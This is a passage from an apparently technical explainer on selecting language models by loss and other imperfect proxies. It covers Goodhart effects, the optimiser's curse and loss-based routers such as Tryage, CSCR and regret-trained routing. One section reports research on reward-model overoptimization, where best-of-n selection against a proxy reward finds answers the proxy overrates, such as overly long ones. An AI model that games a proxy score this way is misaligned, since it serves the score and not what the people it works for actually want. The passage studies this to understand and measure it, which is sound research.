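Quality accounts for a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in scores, so a model with score $m$ has an expected quality of $\rho^2 m$. Let $e_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The scores have a standard deviation of $1/\rho$, so the highest of $n$ scores is $e_n/\rho$ on average. The expected quality of the best-scoring model is therefore

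$$\rho^2 \times \frac{e_n}{\rho} = \rho\, e_n$$

With ten candidates, $e_n$ is 1.54, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 yields a model 1.39 standard deviations above average, while one with a correlation of 0.3 yields a model 0.46 standard deviations above average.

| Candidates | Perfect proxy | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.46 |
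| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.97 |

Adding candidates does little to make up for a bad proxy. Choosing between two models with the good proxy gives a slightly better result than choosing among ten with the bad one. The expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of candidates $n$, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ when $n$ is large. Still, every entry in the table is above zero and each column rises from top to bottom, so under these assumptions, choosing among more candidates never lowers the expected quality.

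### A shortlist of similar models

The correlation in this formula depends on which models are being compared. Huang and colleagues found a strong correlation between loss and benchmark scores across a set of models that ranged from weak to strong. People usually choose from a narrower range of plausible models, where loss is a worse guide.

Suppose the correlation across all models is 0.95. With a quality spread of 1, the error then has a standard deviation of about 0.33. Now take a group of finalists whose quality varies only a fifth as much, while the error stays the same. The correlation among them is

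$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.33^2}} \approx 0.52$$

Nothing about the proxy has changed. There is simply less difference in quality for it to detect.

Choosing by score can lose more among finalists than among models from the full range, even though finalists are more alike. Among ten models from the full range, the best is 1.54 above average and the one with the best score is 1.46 above, a shortfall of 0.08. Among ten finalists, the best is only 0.31 above their average and the one with the best score is 0.16 above. That shortfall is 0.15, nearly twice as large in the same units. It would shrink again if the finalists were almost identical, because then any choice would do. The earlier experiments with weight decay also compared similar models, which differed in a single setting.

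Selecting by the proxy itself also weakens the correlation between proxy and quality among the models that remain. If a developer keeps the 1% of models with the best scores, an overall correlation of 0.95 falls to about 0.69 within that group. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when quality and error are both normally distributed, this correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because expected quality keeps rising anyway, so a weak correlation among the top candidates doesn't imply that choosing them was a mistake. But the proxy can do little to separate those candidates, so the developer should test them in some other way.

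### The optimiser's curse

Selection also makes people too optimistic about what they have chosen. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value is overestimated on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high on average. With 30 options, it is about 2 too high, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

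The curse is weaker when the options really differ. The original article understated how much remains, because of an error in a simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give the right figures:

| Gap between the options' true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
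| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For ten models, the formula gives the winner an average score of 1.71 and an average quality of 1.39 when the correlation is 0.9. When the correlation is 0.3, the average score rises to 5.13 and the average quality falls to 0.46. A developer who read that second score as an estimate of quality would greatly overestimate a model that is only slightly above average.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge, using Bayes' rule. Here that means multiplying each score by $\rho^2$, which turns 5.13 into 0.46. If all the errors have the same spread, the models stay in the same order, so the developer makes the same choice with more realistic expectations. If the spreads differ, the choice can change. Suppose model A has a score of 1.0 with an error spread of 0.3, and model B has a score of 1.5 with an error spread of 1.5, perhaps because B's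 training data was very different from the text used to measure loss. The corrected estimates are 0.92 for A and 0.46 for B.

A developer who fits a line that predicts quality from loss has already made most of this correction, because a regression line pulls extreme predictions towards the average. The correction only works if the new candidates resemble the models she fitted the line to. The winner's curse also returns if she tries many test texts or formulas and reports the one with the best result. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes how the same curse inflates the benefits that researchers in other fields expect from decision rules learned from data.

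### When more selection makes answers worse

So far, the only problem with selection has been that it helps less than hoped. The best-known evidence that it can also do harm comes from reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A reward model can then score new answers without anyone reading them.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how real quality changes as a language model is optimized for higher scores. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote $n$ answers to each prompt, a proxy picked the one it scored highest,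 and the gold model scored that answer.

As $n$ grew, the proxy's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. The gain in gold score closely followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. The constant $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ the later decline, so the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped. Reinforcement learning against the proxy produced the same rise and fall, with a slightly different formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the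 reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

The selection table shows that independent normal error cannot produce this decline, so Gao and colleagues mainly suspect extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers might always be better in the comparisons that a reward model learns from. The model would then reward length, and a hard enough search would find answers far longer than anyone wants.

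Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which increases by only 40% over that range. They compare selection to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy evidence, which is nearly the setting of the formula above. In their theory, the proxy's training data limits the gain, however many answers one generates.

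### Which errors cause a decline

Selecting models by an imperfect proxy doesn't have to make them less useful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score makes all the scores wrong but keeps the ranking correct. Loss includes a constant like this, because the part that even a perfect predictor can't avoid is the same for every model tested on the same text.

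The effect of selection depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the case where quality has an upper limit and the error is independent of quality. Suppose half the candidates are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0). A candidate with a score of 5 is then either good with an error of 4 or bad with an error of 5. The table shows how many times more likely it is to be good than bad.

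| Distribution of errors | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 | 13,360 | about $10^{43}$ |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law (density falls as $1/x^4$) | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.04 |

With normal errors, an error of 5 is so much rarer than an error of 4 that a high score is excellent evidence of quality, and choosing the top scorer from more candidates always helps. With Laplace errors, the evidence stops getting stronger, so the quality of the top scorer levels off. Power-law errors are heavy-tailed, meaning huge errors are rare but not extremely rare. An error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of quality. As the number of candidates grows under power-law errors, the quality of the top scorer first rises and then falls back to the average of a random pick.

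Gui and colleagues conclude that the tail of the errors determines whether quality eventually declines, and the correlation determines when. El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate how early the decline can start. If errors follow a power law, keeping a smaller share of candidates than $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, can be counterproductive. This threshold is nearly half of the candidates at a correlation of 0.9, and 14% at 0.99.

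Quality can even fall below the average of a random pick if bad candidates have more variable scores than good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study this for questions with right and wrong answers. Let right answers score higher on average by $a$, and let the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores be larger by $b$. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

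$$n^\star = e^{a^2/(2b^2)}$$

Suppose right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0. The crossover comes at about 3,000 answers if the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, but at about 7 if it is 1.5. The result depends mostly on the averages when the sample is small and on the extremes when it is large. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this type, selection ended in a decline even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

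Real reward models seem to fail in this way less often than the 2022 experiment might suggest. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured the tails of reward models' scores and found them consistent with light-tailed error. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model on public data and found few failures, all in code generation. But that data had only 32 answers per prompt, and they stress that testing with a given number of answers cannot rule out a decline with more. Gao and colleagues used far more answers, and some of their proxies were very small.

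Gui and colleagues also found a clear decline in accuracy in one controlled test, where a reward model scored answers to mathematics problems without the questions. Accuracy peaked with 4 answers to choose from and was 6 percentage points lower with 256. Most of the decline disappeared when they restored the usual format but masked the question. The unfamiliar format therefore probably caused the decline, which would make this a case of extremal Goodhart.

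### From reward models to loss

A reward model's score is a different proxy from loss. The reward model rates answers that a language model writes, so a search can find answers that it rates too highly. Loss is measured on text somebody else wrote, so a model cannot lower it by writing something deceptive. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured therefore don't imply that models get worse below some level of loss.

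Pretraining is an enormous search for low loss, and it has made models far more capable. This is good evidence that strong optimisation of loss doesn't generally lower quality. One danger is overfitting, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat as an instance of Goodhart's law. Training loss is a proxy for loss on unseen text, and it can keep falling while loss on unseen text rises. Developers can detect this by measuring loss on held-out text.

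The comparison with a reward model is closer when a program generates many answers and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity is then used to score answers, as a reward model would be, and the search can select bad answers that score well, such as repetitive text.

The selection formula, the weaker correlation among finalists, the optimiser's curse and the warning about heavy tails all apply to choosing models by loss, because they depend only on how a proxy's errors are distributed. As an example of a heavy tail, suppose loss has a correlation of 0.9 with quality, but each candidate has a 1% chance of having seen the test text in training. A model that has seen the text is of average quality but always has the lowest loss.

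| Candidates | Chance that at least one saw the text | Expected quality of the model with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.25 |
| 30 | 26% | 1.36 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

Selecting for low loss helps most here with a few dozen candidates, and with a thousand it is no better than picking at random. A developer who compares ten models loses little, since 1.25 is close to the 1.39 she would get if no model had seen the text. A developer who searches through hundreds of saved versions or public models would gain more from measuring loss on text written after the models were trained than from adding candidates.

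## How does a router choose a model from predicted loss?

A router that works by loss has to predict each model's loss from the request alone, whereas a developer choosing between a few models can measure it. The router then picks the model with the lowest predicted loss, usually after adding a penalty for size or price.

The clearest example of a router that chooses a model from predicted loss is an early system, *Tryage* (Hari and Thomson, 2023). Many later routers instead predict whether each model will answer correctly and weigh this against the model's cost, as the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes.

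### Predicting a loss for every model

To build Tryage, Hari and Thomson first ran every model in the candidate pool on a large set of training prompts and recorded the losses. They then trained a small language model, the router, to predict all of these losses from the text of the prompt. Let $L(z, M_i)$ be the true loss of model $M_i$ on prompt $z$, and $\hat L(z, M_i)$ the router's prediction. With $n$ models in the pool, training adjusts the router's parameters $W$ to minimise the average discrepancy $D$ between the two:

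$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(\hat L(z, M_i),\, L(z, M_i)\big)\right]$$

When a new prompt arrives, the router reads it and predicts a loss for each model. The system then chooses

$$\hat M = \arg\min_{M_i}\Big\{\lambda_1 C_1(M_i) + \lambda_2 C_2(M_i) + \dots + \hat L(z, M_i)\Big\}$$

Each $C_j$ is a penalty for something the user wants to avoid, such as a large or outdated model, and the weight $\lambda_j$ sets how much that penalty counts. Hari and Thomson imagine users stating their preferences in the prompt, for example by adding a flag for the smallest model, but in their experiments they set the weight themselves. Once the router has chosen a model, only that model has to run.

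### An exchange rate between loss and size

Suppose a pool contains models with 200, 100 and 20 million parameters, and the penalty is 1 for every 100 million parameters. The last three columns show the predicted loss plus the weighted penalty.

| Model | Predicted loss | Size penalty | Total at $\lambda = 0$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.1$ | Total at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1.20 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 3.20 |
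| Medium | 1.28 | 1.0 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| Small | 1.90 | 0.2 | 1.90 | 1.92 | 2.10 |

The large model has the lowest total when the weight is 0, the medium one when it is 0.1, and the small one when it is 1. The choice changes from large to medium at a weight of 0.08 and from medium to small at about 0.78.

The weight sets how much extra loss the router allows in exchange for using a smaller model. At a weight of 0.1, it allows up to 0.1 nats of extra loss to save 100 million parameters. No user has stated such a rate, and few would be able to. The medium model gives a typical correct word about 8% less probability than the large one does, but that doesn't tell a user how many more of her answers will be wrong.

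The router's choice also depends on how the penalty scales with model size. Hari and Thomson mention the logarithm of the parameter count as a possible penalty, although they used a linear one in their experiment. With the natural logarithm, halving a model's size lowers the penalty by 0.69, whatever the starting size. At a weight of 0.1, switching from the large model to the medium one would then lower the weighted penalty by only 0.07 but raise the loss by 0.08 nats, so the router would keep the large model.

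A weighted sum can also fail to select a model that a user would want. Suppose a fourth model has 70 million parameters and a predicted loss of 1.60. It is smaller than the medium model and has a lower predicted loss than the small one. But it never has the lowest total, because it beats the medium model only at weights above 1.07 and the small one only at weights below 0.6. Someone whose phone can hold at most 70 million parameters would do better to set that as a hard limit and choose the model with the lowest predicted loss among those that fit.

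### Eleven models filling in blanks

Hari and Thomson tested Tryage on 11 models from the BERT family, which predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Some were general, such as RoBERTa, and others specialised in subjects such as patents, finance, medicine or code. The test text came from the Pile, a large public collection that includes web pages, books, program code and patents. The router was a small BERT model, because larger ones had done no better in early trials.

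The Tryage router identified the best model for a prompt 50.9% of the time, compared with 23.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10.8% for Gorilla, and an expected 9.1% for a random pick. Gorilla is a language model trained to find and call other models using written descriptions of them, and it chose a model from the list only about half of the time. Neither Gorilla nor GPT-3.5 Turbo had learned from the models' measured losses. The comparison therefore shows that measured losses are more informative than descriptions, but not that Tryage makes the best use of them.

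RoBERTa is a more demanding comparison because it was the best single model on average. Tryage filled in hidden words more accurately than RoBERTa on several kinds of text, with gains of 17.9% on code from GitHub, 10% on mathematics and about 5% on patents. It sent 98% of the mathematics examples to a model specialised in the C++ programming language. A person sorting prompts by subject probably wouldn't have chosen that model, so predicting losses can uncover strengths that a model's name doesn't suggest.

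The router's predictions were within about 0.1 nats of the true loss. That is accurate enough to rule out the small model in the earlier example, whose loss is 0.62 nats worse than the next model's. But the large and medium models differ by only 0.08 nats, so errors of 0.1 could easily reverse their order and lead the router to choose the wrong one.

In a separate test, Hari and Thomson raised the weight on size in steps and plotted the system's accuracy against the average size of the models it chose. Accepting a 5% reduction in accuracy saved more than half of the computation. Such a curve partly solves the problem of the unstated exchange rate, because a user can see what she would give up before picking a point on it. But the curve is still an average over all prompts, and it measures accuracy only at filling in blanks.

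Predicting hidden words leaves out most of what people ask of a chatbot. Suppose a tenant pastes in her lease and asks whether she can move out early. Scoring each model's guesses at hidden words in the lease shows which model best predicts the wording of leases, but not whether a model can find the relevant clause, account for an exception three pages later, or write a clear reply. BERT-type models don't normally write replies.

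RoBERTa and the original BERT split text into different tokens, so their losses per token are not strictly comparable. Hari and Thomson don't mention a correction for this. Later that year, *Herd* (Hari and Thomson, 2023) kept the router's design but trained it to predict how well each model's answers to exam questions would match the correct ones.

### Routing by the probability of the prompt

Another method avoids predicting a loss by measuring one on the only text available, the prompt itself. Each model scores the prompt, and the one that finds it most probable gets the request. The reasoning comes from Bayes' rule. If $x$ is the prompt and each expert $e$ is equally likely to be the right one beforehand, then

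$$\arg\max_e\, p(e \mid x) = \arg\max_e\, p(x \mid e)$$

The right-hand side picks the expert with the lowest total loss on the prompt.

Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024) built a system in *No Need to Talk* in which this reasoning holds almost by design. Each expert has a tiny router, a language model with 4.4 million parameters. The routers start with random shares of the training text. After each round of training, the system assigns new texts to the routers that give the texts' openings the highest probability, while keeping the shares equal. Once the routers have specialised, each full-sized expert trains on the texts assigned to its router. A new text then goes to the expert whose training text it most resembles.

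With 32 experts of 1.3 billion parameters each, the system's perplexity was almost 18% lower than that of a single model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, which means its loss was about 0.2 nats per token lower. It used less than 3% more computation to produce text. Scores rose by 1 to 3 points on four of five benchmarks. In a test with experts of 335 million parameters, tiny routers did as well as routers the size of the experts, so recognising a kind of text seems to be much easier than predicting it well. The system normally routed on the first 256 tokens, but it still beat the single model when it used only 32.

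This result may not carry over to a pool of models from different developers, because the best model at predicting a question isn't always the best at answering it, even when the loss on the question is exact. Suppose a teenager asks about calculus in slang, with several spelling mistakes. A model trained on forum posts may assign her message a higher probability than a model trained on textbooks does, but the textbook model may explain calculus better.

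Mavromatis, Karypis and Karypis (2024), in *Pack of LLMs*, offer the best evidence that the prompt is nevertheless a useful guide. Instead of picking one model, they mix the models' predictions at every token. In the simpler of their two methods, the weight of model $k$ depends on its loss per token $L_k$ on the prompt:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the mixture favours the model with the lowest loss. If two models have losses of 2.0 and 2.3 nats, their weights are 57% and 43% at a temperature of 1, but 95% and 5% at 0.1. The other method searches for weights that give the mixture itself a low loss on the prompt. Across 25 tasks, the approach beat earlier methods, such as using only the top expert or mixing all the models equally, by 1.7 to 1.9 points on average. However, every model has to process the prompt, and every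 model with a substantial weight has to help generate the answer.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *FlexOlmo*. They further trained three copies of a general 7-billion-parameter model, one each on mathematics, code and educational text, and compared ways of combining all four models. These included a mixture weighted by the probability of the prompt and two routers that used a language model to identify the prompt's subject.

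| Method | Mathematics | Code | Average over eight groups of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model alone | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
| Code model alone | 6.0 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
| Mixture weighted by prompt probability | 21.2 | 22.3 | 43.4 |
| One model, subject named by OLMo | 41.5 | 20.7 | 40.8 |
| One model, subject named by Llama | 21.5 | 17.3 | 40.0 |

The weighted mixture had the best average score of the older methods that Shi and colleagues tested, and it matched the code model on code. But its mathematics score was less than half that of the mathematics model alone, probably because programming tasks look like code, while many school mathematics problems are short stories about shopping or travel, which a general model predicts just as well. Mixing may also lower the score because a weak model can introduce an error into a calculation that the strong one would have finished correctly.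 Naming the subject worked much better with OLMo than with Llama, so that method is not dependable either.

### Perplexity fingerprints

*Cost-Aware Contrastive Routing for LLMs* (Shirkavand, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents CSCR, a router that uses perplexity to describe models rather than rank them. Its developers give every model the same 192 test prompts. Ideally, they would record the model's loss on the correct answer to each prompt, and these 192 numbers would form its "perplexity fingerprint". But companies that sell access to closed models usually hide the probabilities needed to calculate this loss. For those models, the developers instead record the loss that GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, has on the closed model's answer. A low value means that the answer is predictable to GPT-2, which could be because it is clear and conventional or because it is repetitive. The developers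 then rescale each fingerprint to have an average of zero and a standard spread, which removes any overall difference in loss between models.

For a new request, a small network turns the prompt into a list of the same length as the models' fingerprints. The system finds the four models with the most similar fingerprints and chooses among them by similarity and cost. The network learns from records of which models answered which training prompts correctly. Training moves each prompt's list closer to the fingerprints of the models that got it right. It does this separately within each of five price bands, so that cheap models don't displace expensive ones that can handle harder prompts.

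On RouterBench, a benchmark with recorded answers and prices, Shirkavand and colleagues measured accuracy across a range of budgets. CSCR scored 0.711, compared with 0.691 for the best of the other routers, 0.515 for random choice and 0.891 for a perfect router. These scores are little evidence of whether perplexity indicates quality, because the router could learn to use almost any set of distinct fingerprints. On another benchmark, the results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the perplexity fingerprints with ones based on the probabilities that models give to common tokens. Fingerprints matter more when someone adds a model that the router has never seen, because the router has to judge it by its resemblance to familiar models. CSCR also did slightly better than its rivals in a test of this kind, but that test used the token-based fingerprints.

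Other routers use similar signals to help predict whether an answer will be correct. *LLM Router* (2026) tests predictors that combine GPT-2's perplexity on the question with many other features, such as readability and whether answers to similar questions were correct. *ScoutRoute* (2026) runs one small "scout" model on the prompt and uses its internal activity and confidence to predict which of several experts will answer correctly.

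### When a separate predictor knows more than the model

A model's probabilities imply an estimate of its own loss. If a model assigns a 90% probability to a statement being true, the implied expected loss is $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.33$ nats. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a separate loss predictor, such as a router, can improve on this estimate only if the model's probabilities are wrong in a systematic way that the predictor can detect.

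Suppose a model gives every statement a 90% chance of being true. Half of the statements are about history, and 99% of those are true. The other half are about law, and 81% of those are true. Overall, 90% are true, so the model looks perfectly calibrated.

| Subject | Model's self-estimate | Actual average loss | Loss after correcting the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
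| Law | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

A loss predictor that can identify the subject will be more accurate than the model's self-estimate in both history and law. But the same information could improve the model, by changing its probabilities to 99% for history and 81% for law. The self-estimates would then be right, and a predictor that used only the subject would have no advantage.

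A model is multicalibrated when its probabilities are right on average within every group in some large collection, such as all the groups that a certain kind of program can pick out. Gollakota and colleagues measure a loss predictor's advantage $A$ as the amount by which it reduces the average squared error of the self-estimate. For yes-or-no questions and losses between 0 and 1, they show that

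$$\tfrac{1}{2}A_{\max} \le \text{multicalibration error} \le \sqrt{A'_{\max}}$$

$A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage of any predictor in a given class, and $A'_{\max}$ is the same for a slightly larger class. The error in the middle covers groups and weightings derived from those predictors. If this error is zero, no predictor in the class can beat the self-estimate, and if it is large, some predictor in the larger class can. The theorem also applies to log loss if the model's probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

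Predicting a model's loss is easier when the predictor has information that the model lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model built elsewhere but also has the patients' medical histories, which may show where the model tends to go wrong. A router may have a similar advantage if it has learned from the records of many models, or if it is based on a language model that interprets some prompts more accurately than the models in the pool do.

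However, a model can predict its loss well without giving good probabilities. A model that gives every statement a 50% chance of being true always has a loss of about 0.69 nats, whatever the answers are. Its estimate of its own loss is therefore perfect, even if every statement is true and the model is nearly useless.

Gollakota and colleagues ran experiments on two public datasets, about loan defaults and bank marketing. As the theory predicts, loss predictors had a clear advantage over poorly calibrated models and almost none over well-calibrated ones. The models were small classifiers for tabular data, so the size of the effect may be different for language models. But fine-tuning often makes language models less well calibrated, which should increase the advantage of a separate predictor. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) applies the same theory to models that may decline to answer,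 and concludes that how well they choose which questions to skip depends on how well they predict their own mistakes.

The theorem compares the accuracy of two estimates but not the computation each requires. A model has to run to produce its own uncertainty estimate, and a router exists to avoid running every model. A router can therefore be worth using even when its estimates are somewhat worse than the models' own, as long as its estimates are good enough to pick the right model.

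## Why can a router that predicts well still choose badly?

A router can make accurate predictions and still send requests to the wrong models. It may have learned to predict something other than what the user needs. Its errors may be small but still change the choice when two models are nearly tied. Or the request may contain so little useful information that the router relies on averages and picks the same model nearly every time.

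The cost of a bad choice is called regret, the value lost by choosing the selected model instead of the best one available. If $u_m$ is the true value of model $m$'s answer after subtracting its cost, and the router picks model $\hat m$, then

$$\text{regret} = \max_m u_m - u_{\hat m}$$

Regret is zero whenever the router picks the best model, even if its estimates were far off. Prediction error measures how far off the estimates were, whether or not the errors affected the choice.

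### Predicting the wrong quantity

*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (Ogunade, 2026) describes training a router on the wrong quantity and then correcting the mistake. The router decides when to pass a question from a small model to a larger one that needs about eight times as much computation. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The study covered 15 African languages, and the routing test used the 11 in which the small model did better than guessing. The router's inputs were statistics on how spread out a model's internal representation of the sentences is.

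At first, Ogunade trained the router to predict how much the larger model would raise the probability of the correct label. This is closely related to task loss. But Ogunade then judged the router by how many questions the system got right. Two invented questions illustrate the difference:

| | Small model: correct label | Small model: best wrong label | Larger model: correct label | Larger model: best wrong label | Gain in probability | Effect on the answer |
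|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 10% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 30 points | Still wrong |
| Question 2 | 44% | 46% | 49% | 41% | 5 points | Wrong to right |

A router trained on the gain in probability would send the first question to the larger model before the second, although only the second benefits. In the real data, the larger model corrected the small model's answer on 24.7% of questions, turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 11.2%, and made no difference to correctness on the rest. The gain in probability and the gain in correctness correlated at 0.655.

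Different signals predicted the gain in probability and the gain in correctness. Effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the representation spreads, had a rank correlation of −0.127 with the gain in probability but −0.027 with the gain in correctness, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. The small model's confidence had a rank correlation of 0.003 with the gain in probability and −0.099 with the gain in correctness. It makes sense that confidence predicts changes in correctness, because a model that gives two labels similar probabilities is close to switching between them.

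The first experiment had therefore favoured a simple rival method, which sent the larger model the questions where the small model was least confident. Ogunade retrained the router on the gain in correctness and changed nothing else. Each router was trained on ten languages and tested on the eleventh, and all methods sent the same share of questions to the larger model.

| Share sent to the larger model | Random choice | Small model's confidence | Router trained on probability | Router trained on correctness | Perfect router |
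|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 46.1% | 46.8% | 61.3% |
| 40% | 48.6% | 50.6% | 49.8% | 50.4% | 68.8% |
| 60% | 51.9% | 54.3% | 52.4% | 53.5% | 68.8% |
| 80% | 54.8% | 56.4% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 68.8% |

The new target raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points. At a share of 60%, the router now trailed the confidence method by 0.8 points instead of 1.9, and at 20% it moved slightly ahead. The remaining differences are smaller than the typical variation between languages, about 1.8 points, so neither method is clearly better.

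But using the larger model for every question gave 57.7%, more than any of these routers except the perfect one. Correcting the target changed the conclusion about which signal was better, but it didn't produce a router worth using. The study also covers only one task and one pair of models in the routing test, and Ogunade added the comparison of targets after noticing the mistake.

The original target, the gain in probability, makes weak relationships easier to detect because it varies on nearly all questions, while the gain in correctness is zero for most of them. Task loss has the same advantage over accuracy when small models get few answers right. A developer could use the gain in probability to look for promising signals, then train and test the final router on correctness.

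Labels meant to show whether answers are correct can also reflect something else. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) used a language model as a judge to mark answers from four Gemma 4 models. On MMLU's exam questions, the judge gave full marks to 58.3% of the largest model's answers, but 82.1% were correct according to the answer key. The largest model led the smallest by 15.9 points on the judge's marks and 28.9 points on the answer key, so a router trained on the judge's marks would learn to undervalue the larger model on these questions. On medical questions, the judge's marks exaggerated the lead, at 50.7 points compared with 40.4 on the answer key.

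### Errors that change the choice

A router can also choose badly when it predicts the right quantity. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLCascadeRouter*, give a short proof using a router that has already received one answer and must decide whether to stop or call another model. In their example, continuing is worth 0.10 more than stopping:

| | Value of continuing | Value of stopping | Squared error | Choice | Regret |
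|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.10 | 0 | | Continue | |
| Estimate 1 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.040 | Stop | 0.10 |
| Estimate 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.045 | Continue | 0 |

Estimate 1 has the smaller squared error but leads to the wrong choice. Estimate 2 is 0.15 too high for both actions, so the difference between them is still correct. This can happen at any scale. If the true values are $(\delta, 0)$, the estimate $(-\delta, 0)$ has a squared error of $4\delta^2$ and leads to the wrong choice. The estimate $(\delta + K, K)$ leads to the right one, but its squared error is $2K^2$, which is larger whenever $K > \sqrt{2}\,\delta$.

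An error shared by all of a router's loss estimates doesn't affect which model it chooses. A router that misjudges how hard a request is might overestimate every model's loss by 0.5 nats and still pick the best one. An average prediction error, such as Tryage's 0.1 nats, combines these harmless errors with the ones that change the choice.

If every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, regret is at most $2\epsilon$, because the chosen model's estimate can be at most $\epsilon$ too high and the best model's at most $\epsilon$ too low. But a small average error does not guarantee this bound, because estimates may still be far off on individual requests. Picking the highest estimate also favours models whose estimates are too high, which is the optimiser's curse again.

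The same problem arises outside AI. A delivery company may predict the travel time on every road and then have a program use those predictions to find the quickest route, an approach called predict-then-optimise. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) proposed training the predictor on the regret of the resulting decision instead of on prediction error.

In one example, a driver chooses between two roads whose travel times depend on a single measured feature, such as the weather. The true relationships are curved, but the predictor can only fit a straight line for each road. The lines with the lowest squared error follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the slower road over a range of conditions. Lines fitted to minimise regret, the extra travel time from choosing the slower road, fit the data very poorly but cross in the right place,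 so the driver chooses correctly in all 20 training examples.

Straight lines cannot match curved data, so the predictor in this example must make errors somewhere. Training on regret moves those errors to where they do not worsen the decision. A flexible enough predictor with unlimited data would not face this trade-off. Elmachtoub and Grigas note that the predictions with the lowest squared error would then be the true averages, which also lead to the best decisions. In their experiments, training on regret generally helped more as the predictor became less able to fit the true relationship.

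### How much training on regret helps

Regret is hard to train on directly because the usual training methods need a quantity that changes gradually. A slight change in an estimate usually leaves the router's choice, and therefore the regret, unchanged, but the regret jumps when the router switches to a different model. *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) makes the regret change gradually by having the router give each model a probability and averaging the regret over those probabilities. As training goes on, the probability shifts towards the best model.

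They tested this on more than 44,000 prompts with recorded answers from 13 models. To imitate the logs of a real service, they kept only one model's result for each prompt and estimated the others. The value of an answer was its quality minus $\lambda$ times its cost. The methods in the first two rows below use the same kind of network and the same estimated values, and differ only in what they are trained to minimise. The method in the third row estimates quality and cost separately, based on results for similar past prompts.

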